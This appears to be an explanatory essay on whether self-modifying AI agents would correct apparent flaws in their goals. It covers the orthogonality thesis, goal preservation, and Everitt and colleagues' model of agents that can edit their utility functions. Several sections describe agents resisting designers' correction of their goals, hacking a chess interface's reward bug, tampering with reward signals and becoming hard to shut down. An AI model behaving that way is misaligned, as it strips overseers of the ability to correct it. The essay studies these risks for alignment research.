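# Would a self-modifying agent pay a small price to correct apparent flaws in its own goals?

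## The argument that missing goals would be cheap to add, and the reply

A self-modifying agent can deliberately change its own workings, including its goals. No one has met such an agent with full control over itself, but people who think about advanced artificial intelligence or intelligent aliens disagree about what it would do if its goals looked defective to an observer. Some expect an agent that controlled whole solar systems to fix the defect, because adding humor or kindness would use so little of its resources that it would hardly notice. Others reply that the agent will choose its changes according to what it already cares about, which may give it no reason to add humor or kindness, however few resources they would take.

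Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a short dialogue in which two birds argue both positions. It opens *Orthogonality*, a page of the online resources for their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that superintelligent AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods.

### The birds and their nests

The birds evolved a deep intuition that a nest is "correct" only if it holds a prime number of stones. For example, they consider a nest of 13 stones correct, but not a nest of 9.

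Yudkowsky had used the device before, in his parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008). It describes a people who care above everything about prime-numbered heaps of pebbles but cannot explain what makes a heap correct. An ancient leader, Biko, proclaimed 91 correct, but 91 is 7 times 13, and later generations scattered his heaps. The Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving AI, and most of them see no danger. They are sure that if Biko had built a machine to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would have seen its mistake once it grew smart enough and rewritten its goal to favor 101 or 103.

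The Pebblesorters trust in the machine's intelligence. Boy-Bird, in the later dialogue, starts with the same trust and adds an argument about money. His friend Girl-Bird has said she would be surprised to find aliens with a sense of humor, and he suspects she thinks nests and jokes are arbitrary. That is not quite her view. She holds that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question birds ask by nature. Whether a joke has the complicated property birds call funny is also a matter of fact, and an alien could learn to work it out but wouldn't be delighted by the result. She reminds Boy-Bird that he loves vanilla bird seed, and that he can't will himself to prefer chocolate or use logic to make an alien like vanilla.

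Boy-Bird finds this depressing. He suggests that if the aliens thought for long enough, they would realize what they were missing and correct it. Girl-Bird allows that aliens might want to grow and add new goals, but she asks why they would pick those exact ones. He replies that by the time the aliens can edit themselves freely, they will probably be traveling among the stars, and correct nests and research into humor would each take a tiny fraction of their resources. With that much wealth, he argues, they would hardly need to care about these goals to add them.

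Girl-Bird answers that he has misunderstood her. She is describing aliens who don't care about nests at all, rather than aliens who care a little but won't spend resources on them. If these aliens went looking for something to add to themselves, they would add other things that better served their own strange purposes. Love and friendship do seem to her less of an evolutionary accident than humor, and she thinks quite a few species might have them. She is less hopeful about any thinking machine the aliens might build, because building it would be so unlike evolution.

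### Wanting, and wanting to want

The dispute relies on a few terms from decision theory, the study of how agents choose. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because that helps with another goal. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, Yudkowsky and Soares (who write "terminal" for "final") give fun and delicious food as examples of final goals, and manufacturing plastic as an example of an instrumental one, since people make plastic because it is useful. Similarly, most people who drink orange juice do so simply because they like the taste, but they open the car door in order to drive to the shop for more.

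A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. An evening with orange juice might get 10 and an evening without it 4. To choose between actions, the agent works out the *expected* utility of each, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between utility and expected utility with a shopper who learns that the juice aisle is empty. The expected utility of the trip drops, but the shopper likes juice exactly as much as before. In the standard theory, new information changes an agent's plans but not its utility function.

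Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to its own workings. Humans can do this only in a weak form. Someone with a short temper may spend years practicing patience, while a program that understood its own code could make the equivalent change directly. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. The person with the temper has one, and so does a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away.

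When an agent decides whether to change itself, its existing preferences are everything it cares about, and they include its meta-preferences. This matters for Boy-Bird's case because an alien might take no pleasure in jokes and still want to become a creature that does. Acquiring a sense of humor would then serve a preference it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a wish is improbable in an AI that starts out with alien goals. They write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that an AI indifferent to human welfare "probably also doesn't care about caring about human welfare." The definition of a meta-preference still allows for an AI that is indifferent to human welfare but wants to care about it.

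### The argument in five premises

Boy-Bird never lays out his reasoning in steps. Written out, the argument from cheapness goes like this, with Girl-Bird's response to each premise in brackets:

1. The agent can edit itself, including its goals. (She agrees.)
2. The agent is very rich. (She agrees.)
3. Adding the missing goal, and then serving it, would take a tiny share of that wealth. (She agrees.)
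4. The lack of that goal is a flaw. (She disagrees, if "flaw" means something the agent has reason to mend.)
5. Agents repair their flaws when repair is cheap. (She can agree only about what the agent itself counts as a flaw.)

The conclusion that the agent will add the goal follows only if "flaw" means the same thing in the fourth and fifth premises. By the birds' standard, the aliens do have a flaw, but there is no reason to expect aliens to put even a little effort into fixing what birds dislike. They would quite plausibly fix something that fell short by their own standard if it took little effort, but Boy-Bird has given no reason to think they have such a flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about machines when they say that an AI that fixes its own flaws will go by its current idea of what a flaw is.

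Some shortcomings are flaws by nearly any agent's standards. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that keeps mispredicting the results of biology experiments will do worse at almost any goal, so almost any agent would want to predict better. A missing sense of humor, which Boy-Bird seems to regard as the same kind of flaw, does not hinder the aliens' projects unless a project involves someone who likes jokes.

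Boy-Bird could still rescue his argument, but he would have to find a preference the aliens already have that favors humor or correct nests, such as a wish for a more varied mental life. The fourth premise would then be true by the aliens' own standards, and the low price would matter a good deal. So far he has talked only about the aliens' wealth, which doesn't show whether they have any such preference.

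### Caring a little and not caring at all

Girl-Bird answers that the missing goal has no priority for the aliens, rather than a low one, and that if they do look for new goals, they will choose different ones. Either claim could be true of an agent without the other.

A low price matters only if the aliens give correct nests some positive weight, where a goal's weight is how much one unit of it counts in the agent's total score. If the weight is minute but positive, Boy-Bird is right to bring up the price, because the nests are worth paying for at a low enough price. If the weight is zero, the nests add nothing to the aliens' score, so any cost is too much, however wealthy they are. Cutting the cost from a billionth of their wealth to a trillionth makes no difference.

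The same question arises in an exchange about whether an AI would spare humanity. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives reflection and growing ability, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). A commenter pressed him to argue for this claim, reasoning that a very powerful AI would give up so little by leaving people alive that even a tiny preference for them to survive or to die would decide the outcome. The two disagree about how likely an AI is to care a little, and how little it would give up by sparing people isn't evidence either way.

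People may find Boy-Bird persuasive because they themselves pick up small concerns so readily. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that at least one reader of the nest parable will bring forty-one stones, a prime number, indoors for a while just to prove a point about the diversity of human values. They guess that this readiness to care a bit about any concept one meets is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past, and that AIs will mostly lack it. They also warn against picturing a partly humanlike AI as having the full set of human values in weaker form. It may have a few of them, or distorted versions, and lack the rest entirely.

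The claim about different goals applies when the aliens do want new ones. Boy-Bird proposes correct nests, jokes and vanilla seed, which are the tastes of his own species. But a spacefaring civilization could add practically any goal with little effort, including a passion for nests of nine stones, so ease alone gives the aliens no reason to choose one goal over another. They have to rank the candidates somehow, and they can only use their existing preferences. Boy-Bird is in the same position. If bird technology ever allowed it, he could presumably learn to cherish nine-stone nests with modest effort, but he shows no wish to.

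If goals are easy to edit, they are also easy to remove. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that starts with a drive something like human curiosity. If it has no attachment to the drive, it may prefer to calculate explicitly how much a piece of information is worth, and delete the curiosity.

The claim about different goals is the more speculative of the two. It holds only if the aliens' way of choosing doesn't lead them to humor, and Girl-Bird cannot know whether it does. She has already conceded that love and friendship might arise in many species. Her claim is strongest for values that look most like accidents of one species' history, such as a preference for prime-numbered nests.

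### The cube maximizer

Aliens are a slightly weak example because they evolved, as the birds did, and could have something in common with them. Yudkowsky and Soares give a stronger example, the cube maximizer, in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* This AI's only final goal is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It can understand itself completely and rewrite any part of itself, but it makes only rewrites that lead to more cubes.

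Suppose someone suggests that the cube maximizer redesign itself to pursue happiness. It turns the suggestion down because an AI that pursued happiness would not produce more cubes. It has not overlooked anything. It could predict exactly which jokes a person will laugh at, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a smart enough version would beat humans at calculating which action is the most moral. But it would still choose whichever available action leads to the most cubes, regardless of which is the most moral.

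For readers who doubt that a real mind would be so simple, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a second version in a footnote. In it, the AI has many complicated preferences, for experiences and intricate devices, but a few stars' worth of energy is enough to satisfy most of them. Everything beyond those few stars still goes into cubes, and the rest of their reasoning still applies, with occasional caveats. It works less well as a reply to the argument that missing goals would take few resources to add. An agent with many preferences is more likely to have a liking for humor, or for new goals in general, and a few stars' worth of energy could produce a great many joke books, so the one-goal version is the clearer counterexample to Boy-Bird.

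### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This contradicts an objection Boy-Bird might raise, that nothing so intelligent could have so pointless a goal. The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where it describes axes at right angles, so that a point's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He can therefore leave open whether a fully *rational* agent would also have to recognize moral truths, an objection that moral realists raise. He admits a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a very intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not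 stay intelligent for long.

The basic argument for the thesis starts with a competent person who desperately needs to sell titanium cubes to feed a family. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this person wouldn't stop making cubes out of boredom, unless something else paid as well. So a mind can do all the thinking that cube-making takes while finding cubes dull. They then imagine another mind in which the same calculations steer action directly, without the further aim of earning money or feeding a family. They argue that if the thinking is possible in the paid worker, it is also possible in this mind, which would pursue cubes for their own sake.

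Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a version of the argument in which strange aliens credibly offer humans a million dollars for each paperclip. Humans would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield or searching for a better plan, and they would still remember to eat. Arbital's weak form of the thesis is that at least one possible agent design would pursue paperclips in this way without being paid. The strong form is that such an agent needs no blind spots or twisted reasoning, and that pursuing the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Some goals are impossible however much anyone is paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

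Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that an agent that wants resources only to make paperclips can gather them almost as well as one that values them for their own sake. To make paperclips on a grand scale, an agent has to bring matter under its control. That requires exploring space, which requires building probes, which requires laying rails to move carts of titanium, and no step may undermine the ones it is meant to serve. Nearly all of the thinking goes into the probes and rails, and most of that work stays the same if the top goal is hoarding resources instead of making paperclips. Even if checking every step against the paperclip goal took 5 percent more computation, the agent should do it, since a subsystem that hoarded resources and never gave them back would be worse than useless to it.

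The comparison between the paid worker and the unpaid mind is weaker when the mind can modify itself. The worker can be bored by cubes for a whole career and still want to feed the family. A cube maximizer has to keep cubes as its goal while it inspects and rewrites itself, and the example of the worker doesn't establish that it can. By Arbital's own account, the thesis would be in doubt if every goal except benevolence were especially hard to keep, and formal models of goal change bear on whether that is so. In the comments on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called 99 percent confidence in the thesis much too high. He worried mainly about efficiency, since systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence might, for example, have a fundamental advantage over the rest. This is a serious doubt about the strong form of the thesis, but it doesn't help Boy-Bird's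 case, because Christiano thought that most of the plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be bad, and that human values were much more likely to lose out than the goal of making paperclips.

### Possible minds and probable ones

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it has no bearing on how hard a particular goal is to build. Any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instill than others.

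How much the orthogonality thesis damages Boy-Bird's argument therefore depends on how much he wants to claim. If he means that *any* rich, self-editing agent would give itself a sense of humor, one possible counterexample, such as the cube maximizer, is enough to refute him. He could make the weaker claim that the agents evolution or engineers actually produce will mostly have preferences that favor such additions. The thesis doesn't count against that claim, and assessing it requires evidence about how minds acquire their preferences.

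Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network's numbers bit by bit to improve its score, most readily produces preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. In the book itself, just after the original nest parable, they predict that most alien species would not choose a civilization of prime-numbered nests, and that most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people. They compare both predictions to predicting that a lottery ticket won't win.

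Readers in LessWrong's *iabied misc discussion thread* took this passage for a bare counting argument and objected. The person who opened the thread granted that a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but did not see why people aiming at it would therefore miss. Another commenter called the mistake a "random potshot" fallacy, because it treats every possible mind as equally likely to be built. The objection seems right against an inference from numbers alone. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast about AI also depends on their account of training, which could be wrong even if the orthogonality thesis is true. Girl-Bird's low hopes for the aliens' machine are open to the same doubt, since she bases them on how the machine would come about.

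## How an agent scores a change to its own goals

However an agent came by its preferences, it has to use them when it decides whether to edit itself. Suppose someone proposes that the cube maximizer add a second final goal, the happiness of people. The agent could reach a decision in four steps:

1. It lists the edits it could make, including the option of making none.
2. For each edit, it predicts how the edited agent would act. An agent that also wanted people to be happy would spend some of its titanium and energy on them.
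3. It gives each of the resulting futures a score.
4. It makes whichever edit leads to the highest-scoring future.

A real agent could not list every possible edit, and it would have to allow for the risk that an edit goes wrong. But most of the disagreement is about the third step. The cube maximizer's present utility function counts only cubes. The edited agent would have a different utility function, which might rate the edit highly. An agent that scores futures by its present function can therefore reach the opposite decision from one that uses the function it would have after the edit.

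### Why an agent would keep its goals

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to keep its present final goals so that its future self will pursue them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system would have this tendency. He argued that a system that pursues goals will want to model and improve its own workings. In doing so, it will clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which it will then protect from modification. It will also protect the way it measures utility, presumably because faulty measurement could lead it to believe it was succeeding while it achieved nothing. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

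Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012, which he called "goal-content integrity." An agent is more likely to act next year to achieve its present final goals if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals. An agent that wants cubes will drop the instrumental goal of mining asteroids as soon as it finds a better source of titanium.

Bostrom thinks goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program can copy itself or move to another computer, so losing one running copy may hardly affect whether its goals are achieved. But if every copy's goals changed, nothing would still be working toward the original ones.

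He also objects to Omohundro's word "drive." Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, but the word suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Filing a tax return helps most people get other things they want, but no one would normally say they have a drive to do it. The cube maximizer will keep its goal if it calculates that doing so will lead to more cubes, even if it feels no attachment to them. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals, such as when the change makes others willing to trade with it.

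This reasoning may be easier to accept in a person. Suppose someone offers a nurse a free, perfectly safe pill that would make her love titanium cubes more than anything else. She can foresee that she would quit her job, sell her house to buy titanium and forget her children's birthdays. She also knows she would be glad she had taken the pill, because it led to so many cubes. Almost anyone in her position would refuse. Her later gladness would be sincere, but she cares about her children now, and the pill would leave her caring much less about them.

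She might still give that gratitude some weight, since most people want to be happy later on. If she were miserable enough, the prospect of decades of delight might even persuade her to take the pill, but she would take it because she already wanted to be happy. The cube maximizer doesn't want to be pleased with its life, so predicting that its future self would love a new goal gives it no reason to adopt that goal.

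A weaker pill that led the nurse to spend one afternoon a year on cubes would take away almost nothing she cares about, but she would still want a reason to take it.

### A model of an agent that can edit its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for situations where it fails.

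The analysis starts with a standard model in which an agent and its environment take turns. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. The agent has beliefs about how likely each percept is, and a *policy*, which is a rule that picks its next action given everything that has happened so far. A utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers after multiplying each one by one more factor of γ (gamma) than the step before. Because γ is a fraction, later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, an agent that gets full utility at every step has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the maximum total is 1/(1 − γ).

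Everitt and colleagues then add self-modification by giving every action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't want to change selects the function it already has. They also define a version in which the agent selects its next policy directly, with mostly similar results.

The model exaggerates what an agent could do by allowing any modification at any time. This exaggeration is deliberate. The main result is that a certain sort of agent refrains from harmful modifications even when it can make any of them, so it also covers agents with fewer opportunities.

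The main example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move, it receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either player has just won. At the start, its utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects it to use its intelligence to find good moves. However, the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 from then on, whatever happens on the board.

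### Three ways to score the same command

Whether the chess agent types the command depends on how it evaluates its options. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The utility function the agent starts with is u₁, the one it selects for the next step is u₂, and so on. Everything that has happened by the end of step 1 is h₁.

The hedonistic agent scores each moment by the utility function it will have by then. It maximizes the expected value of

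u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

Suppose honest chess would earn the agent an average reward of 0.5 per step. With γ at 0.9, honest play is worth 5 and typing the command is worth 10. Since 10 is the highest total possible, no chess strategy can beat the command. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that, for a hedonistic agent, no policy does better than always choosing the function that gives 1 to everything. They add that an equivalent result holds for a hedonistic agent that foresees how the edit will change its behavior, so foresight isn't enough to prevent the edit.

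After the edit, the agent can play terrible chess and still get a utility of 1. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep getting that utility, which makes it hard to shut down. Everitt and colleagues also describe milder failures, in which the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

The ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but it assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions no matter what it does to itself. It maximizes the expected value of

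u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

where it expects all the actions in those histories to come from its present policy. To this agent, typing the command looks exactly as good as leaving it alone, because it expects to play the same chess either way. A second theorem confirms that two policies that differ only in a self-modification get equal scores (given that no policy takes past edits into account when it acts). An ignorant agent may therefore edit itself at any moment by accident, and the edit may be disastrous. Everitt and colleagues count physical damage as a form of self-modification too, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and harms its own computer. They think designers are likely to build ignorant agents if they picture the agent as standing outside the world it acts on.

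The realistic agent maximizes the same sum of u₁ terms, but it predicts that the edit will change how its successor acts. Once every move is worth 1, its future self will have no reason to prefer a winning move to an illegal one. That makes the command a poor choice for winning chess games, so the agent doesn't type it.

To preserve its goals, an agent therefore has to anticipate what its edits will do and judge the result by its current utility function. The hedonistic agent can anticipate the effects and still fail because it judges them by the wrong function. The ignorant agent fails because it doesn't anticipate them, even though it uses the right function.

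### What the theorem on realistic agents proves

The main theorem concerns an agent whose initial policy is the best possible by the realistic scoring method. At every later step, whatever the environment has done, the agent's current policy will choose an action that is as good by u₁ as the one its initial policy would have chosen.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent's action today, which includes choosing tomorrow's policy, is the best available as measured by u₁. If the chosen policy would act worse by u₁ after even one of tomorrow's possible percepts, the expected total would be lower, because the model gives every percept a nonzero probability. The agent could then have done better by making the same move in the world and keeping its original policy, which contradicts the assumption that today's action was the best. Tomorrow's policy must therefore be as good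 as the original, and the same reasoning applies to the day after.

Bill Hibbard proved a weaker result in 2012, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This offers little reassurance, because it also holds for ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that modify them badly. Everitt and colleagues show that *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids bad modifications, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

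The theorem still allows harmless edits. A realistic agent might rewrite its code to run faster, or delete a rule against working on the Moon if it was never going to work there anyway. It might also pick up a liking for jokes, since it would be indifferent to the change as long as the liking never led it to do anything worse by its original goal. If the liking would reduce the expected number of cubes, the realistic cube maximizer would reject the change.

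Everitt and colleagues' theorems assume, among other things, that utility functions and beliefs are "modification-independent," which matters a lot for the birds' dispute. Under this assumption, a utility function may depend on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, but not on which edits it has made to itself. An alien that wanted to have a sense of humor for its own sake would break the assumption, because it would care which of two agents it became even if both did the same things. Because the theorems leave out such meta-preferences, they can't show that an agent with a wish to become kinder would decline to do so.

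Under the assumption about beliefs, the environment doesn't react to the edits themselves, so the model also excludes a trading partner who inspects the agent's code and offers better terms if the agent values honesty. Everitt and colleagues regard the assumption as mainly technical, which seems fair because they want to find safe designs. It is a larger restriction for predicting how agents behave among other agents.

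They also assume that the agent knows what each edit would do to it, and they call removing this assumption an important next step. The result about hedonistic agents holds only if the possible edits include the function that is always 1. Without that function, a hedonistic agent would choose the most easily satisfied goal available.

The theorem also doesn't show whether real agents will be realistic. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by u₁, since that is what they maximize. They associate the hedonistic incentive with reinforcement learning, the method of training agents with rewards, and warn that many general AI systems are built around that method. Even a realistic chess agent might tamper with the chess program so that it sends high rewards for lost games. The agent's utility function would stay the same, but the rewards would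 become meaningless.

A realistic agent can be a problem for the people who build it. If they made a mistake in u₁, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent's utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it will prefer to edit itself so that it stops learning.

### The same three options in numbers

Scores can illustrate the argument that an agent would correct its goals because it would give up little by doing so. Suppose the cube maximizer can keep cubes as its only goal, add happiness as a second goal, or switch to a goal that is trivially met, such as wanting one to equal one. The table gives made-up scores from 0 to 1. By the agent's current goals, 1 means as many cubes as physics allows.

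| Option | Score by current goals | Score by the successor's own goals | Score an ignorant agent expects | Outsider's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cubes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| Add happiness | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Switch to a trivially met goal | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | |

The score of 0.90 is based on the assumption that happiness is a satiable goal, meaning that once it is fully met, more resources add nothing to it. If the successor can meet it with a small share of its resources and gives equal weight to cubes and happiness, the score is half of 0.79 plus half of 1, or about 0.90. An agent that switched to the trivial goal would be completely satisfied despite making no cubes.

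A realistic agent scores the change by its current goals, so it keeps cubes. The difference between 0.80 and 0.79 is Boy-Bird's small cost. If that cost were a hundred times smaller, adding happiness would score 0.7999, still below 0.80.

A hedonistic agent scores a change by how well its successor would satisfy the successor's own goals. Boy-Bird might favor this method, since 0.90 is higher than 0.80, but he would not like the result. The trivial goal that one equals one scores 1, so the agent would adopt it instead of happiness. It would also pass over humor and kindness unless they happened to be the easiest goals to satisfy.

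The comparison between 0.90 and 0.80 is also less meaningful than it looks, because numbers from two different utility functions have no natural common scale. Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten would leave the agent's choices unchanged. Everitt and colleagues impose a common scale by limiting every function to the range from 0 to 1. The successor's 0.90 means that it gets most of what it wants, not that the future contains more of anything the cube maximizer values.

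An ignorant agent expects a score of 0.80 whatever it does, so it would add happiness only by chance and could just as easily adopt the trivial goal.

Suppose an outsider cares about happiness and would like the agent to care about it too. Of the four standards, the outsider's is the only one under which adding happiness ranks above both alternatives. It is an outside standard, meaning a measure of better and worse goals that the agent does not use in deciding. The argument that the agent would add happiness because doing so requires little sacrifice works only if the outsider's scores determine the agent's choice.

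A small change to the agent's existing preferences would reverse the result. If the cube maximizer already wanted to be the sort of agent that cares about happiness, and valued this at 0.02, then adding happiness to its goals would score 0.81 by its current goals, which is higher than leaving them unchanged. With that extra preference, though, it would no longer be a pure cube maximizer.

### Is it ever irrational to abandon a goal?

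So far, the case against Boy-Bird has relied on agents that judge the future by their current goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals for this reason. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want to predict how agents behave whatever their goals, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by dropping a goal.

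In one example from Southan and colleagues, slightly simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She spends the first day painting and never presses the button. On the second day, she no longer wants the wall to be blue and leaves it unfinished. They conclude that she was not irrational on either day, since she worked toward the goal while she had it and had no such goal to neglect afterward. They call this the timing problem, because there is no time at which Marian fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

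The conclusion is less strange than it may sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a "wide-scope" view, on which rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending to take that means. Someone who wants to get fit but won't exercise can comply by exercising or by giving up on fitness. They could also stop believing that exercise is necessary, although critics of the view find that less rational than the other two options.

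The obvious response is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she leaves the button alone. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. A painter who pours tomorrow's blue paint down the drain tonight is irrational tonight, even though he won't fail to finish the wall until tomorrow. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure one will lack the means to one's goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. The painter will still want a blue wall when he finds that he can't have one, whereas Marian will no longer have her goal by the time it goes unmet. She therefore never fails at a goal she still has.

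A critic has replied that irrationality is failing to take the means a goal requires, rather than failing to achieve the goal. The painter would have been just as irrational if a kind neighbor had finished the wall during the night. Marian could see on the first day that the wall would stay unfinished unless she kept her goal. On this view, she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall blue and knew she was giving up something she needed to finish it.

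The critic seems to be right, at least about goals like Marian's. Some desires matter only while they last. A man who plans to buy lunch at noon because he expects to be hungry loses nothing if his hunger goes away at eleven. But a mother who wants her son to recover from an operation would not think it just as good to stop caring about him, because she wants him to be well, not merely to avoid having an unsatisfied wish. Similarly, the cube maximizer wants there to be cubes, whether or not it still wants them when they exist.

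Other critics make the point by looking at how an agent adds up future value. Suppose the cube maximizer will make 10 cubes a day for three days, but after the first day it could turn itself into a baker that makes 20 cakes a day. If it judges all three days by the first day's goal, staying gives 30 cubes and switching gives 10. If it judges each day by that day's goal, with one point per cube or cake, staying gives 30 points and switching gives 10 + 20 + 20, or 50. An agent that adds up value in the second way wants to change its goals to whatever is easiest to satisfy, like the hedonistic chess player.

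An agent that looked only one step ahead would expect 10 cubes from an ordinary day's work and 10 cubes from a day's work that ended with it becoming a baker, so it would have no preference between them. Some critics think the timing problem arises only for agents this short-sighted, which would probably not be capable enough to rewrite themselves.

Neither calculation quite captures the view of Southan and colleagues. They think a far-sighted agent could know that it will make fewer cubes after the change and still not be making a mistake, because missing cubes are not a failure for an agent that has stopped wanting them. They do not claim that agents will seek out easy goals or that agents are short-sighted. Their claim is about what counts as a rational error, which a formula for what an agent maximizes doesn't settle. The formulas do show that an agent whose decisions follow today's goals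 throughout will keep those goals, whether or not changing them would be irrational.

### What follows if changing goals is allowed

Even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument helps Boy-Bird very little, because the timing problem doesn't favor humor or kindness. The argument would permit the cube maximizer to add happiness to its goals, but it would equally permit the maximizer to adopt a passion for nests of nine stones or abandon all its goals.

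The permission also doesn't depend on how many cubes the agent would lose by making the change. Abandoning cubes altogether would lose the most, and Southan and colleagues would not call it irrational. If they are right, additions that lose only a few cubes have no special status among the changes that means-rationality allows.

Their conclusion weakens one argument for Girl-Bird's side, that *any* rational agent must keep its goals. Anyone who makes that claim would have to give it up or win the argument about Marian. Girl-Bird doesn't need such a strong claim, since she could be right even about aliens whose goals changed every week.

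Most capable agents may also preserve their goals for reasons other than a general law of rationality. One critic of the timing problem thinks people will plausibly build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals, partly because people reason roughly this way themselves. The same critic believes that no one has yet given a satisfactory formal account of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals. These are guesses about which agents will exist, and they could be wrong even if the theorem about realistic agents is correct.

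Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent called Sia would tend to choose if her desires were picked at random. He finds that instrumental rationality gives her a bias toward preserving her desires, as Bostrom conjectured. Roughly, a future self who shares Sia's desires will choose what she would have chosen, while one with different desires may choose something she likes less. A commenter objected that none of Gallow's models includes an action like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that he had aimed to prove things about every decision Sia might face, and that he had extended his first results from single choices to sequences of choices. The bias is weaker than a requirement because some randomly chosen desires will favor a change, but random desires have no particular tendency to favor the changes that birds or humans would like.

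## What a small cost amounts to

Boy-Bird calls humor cheap because it would use up a tiny share of the aliens' wealth. But an agent deciding whether to pay also has to know what it would get in return, which depends on its utility function. Agents with different utility functions may therefore spend very different amounts at the same price, or nothing at all.

Suppose the cube maximizer controls a trillion units of matter and can turn each unit into one titanium cube. Someone asks it to use a billionth of that matter, or 1,000 units, to make jokes.

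### Four agents with the same wealth

The ordinary cube maximizer gives jokes no weight. It would lose 1,000 cubes and gain nothing it values, so it refuses to spend even one unit, however rich it is.

Now suppose the agent does care about jokes, and its utility is

cubes + 0.001 × jokes

If one unit of matter makes one joke, each unit is worth 1 point as a cube and 0.001 points as a joke. Using 1,000 units for jokes would lose the agent 1,000 points and gain it 1. The agent would accept a free joke, but it will never make one, however much matter it has, because the same matter is worth a thousand times more as a cube.

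Boy-Bird is probably imagining an agent that gets less out of each extra cube, as people do with most things they buy. The natural logarithm, written ln, behaves like this. It keeps rising, but each doubling adds only the same fixed amount. Suppose the agent's utility is

ln(cubes) + 0.001 × ln(jokes)

If the agent already uses x units of matter for jokes, using one more adds about 0.001/x to its utility and subtracts about 1/(10¹² − x), because it makes one fewer cube. Its utility is highest when these two amounts are equal. If w is the weight of 0.001, this happens when jokes get a share w/(1 + w) of its matter, or about 999 million units. The agent therefore needs no persuasion to use 1,000 units for jokes, since it already wants to use about a million times as many.

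The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under this formula an agent with no jokes would give up almost any amount of its resources for its first one. Replacing ln(jokes) with ln(1 + jokes) removes the problem and barely changes the answer. The first joke is now worth roughly w, the agent's weight on jokes, while one cube out of a trillion is worth about a trillionth. An agent with a trillion units will therefore make jokes if w is more than about a trillionth, but an agent with only 100 units needs a w of more than about a hundredth. Boy-Bird is right that the richer such agents are, the less they need to care about jokes to make them. But these agents already give jokes some weight, so they can make them without editing their goals.

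The fourth agent has a satiable goal. It wants a billion cubes and no more. Once it has them, it still has 999 billion units of matter, so using 1,000 on jokes neither hinders nor helps its goal. It is indifferent between making jokes, making gravel and leaving the matter where it is.

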